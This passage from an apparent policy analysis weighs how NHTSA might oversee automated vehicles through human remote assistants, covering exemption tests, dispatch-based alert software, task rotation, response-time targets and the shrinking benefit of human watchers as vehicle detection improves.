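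Binding performance requirements for automated driving will take time. NHTSA says it began work on them in March 2026 and that the United States voted for the global regulation in June. The draft of that regulation included a safety case and monitoring after deployment. Until binding requirements exist, NHTSA could include specific tests in the terms of an exemption, such as whether the car stops short of smoke or standing water.

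Software that alerts a person to trouble could be available sooner. For example, a program could compare each car's route with fire department dispatches and show an assistant any car approaching a fire. One person could then cover many more vehicles. The software has to use different information than the ADS does, though, or it will tend to miss the same dangers. Assistants may also pay less attention when the software isn't alerting them.

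Assistants could easily rotate between tasks, for example by watching for 30 minutes and then answering requests for 30 minutes. Inspectors could check this from the work schedule. Rotation would help with boredom, but it would not reduce the time an assistant needs to look at the right car and understand the scene, so it cannot make up for too many vehicles per person.

A response-time target, such as answering 95% of requests within ten seconds, is the easiest measure to enforce because the software already records the times. It would have exposed the overload during the San Francisco power failure. But it does not address errors the vehicle misses, and it encourages hasty answers unless the regulator also checks the answers' accuracy.

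These measures can be combined, but each one reduces the harm left for the others to prevent. If better detection by the vehicle prevents 46% of the harm, a person who watches five vehicles can prevent at most 24% of what remains, or 13% of the original harm. The watcher then prevents about half as much harm for the same cost. A requirement to watch is therefore easiest to justify while a vehicle is new, and NHTSA could let it expire once the vehicle passes tests for the dangers the watcher was meant to catch.
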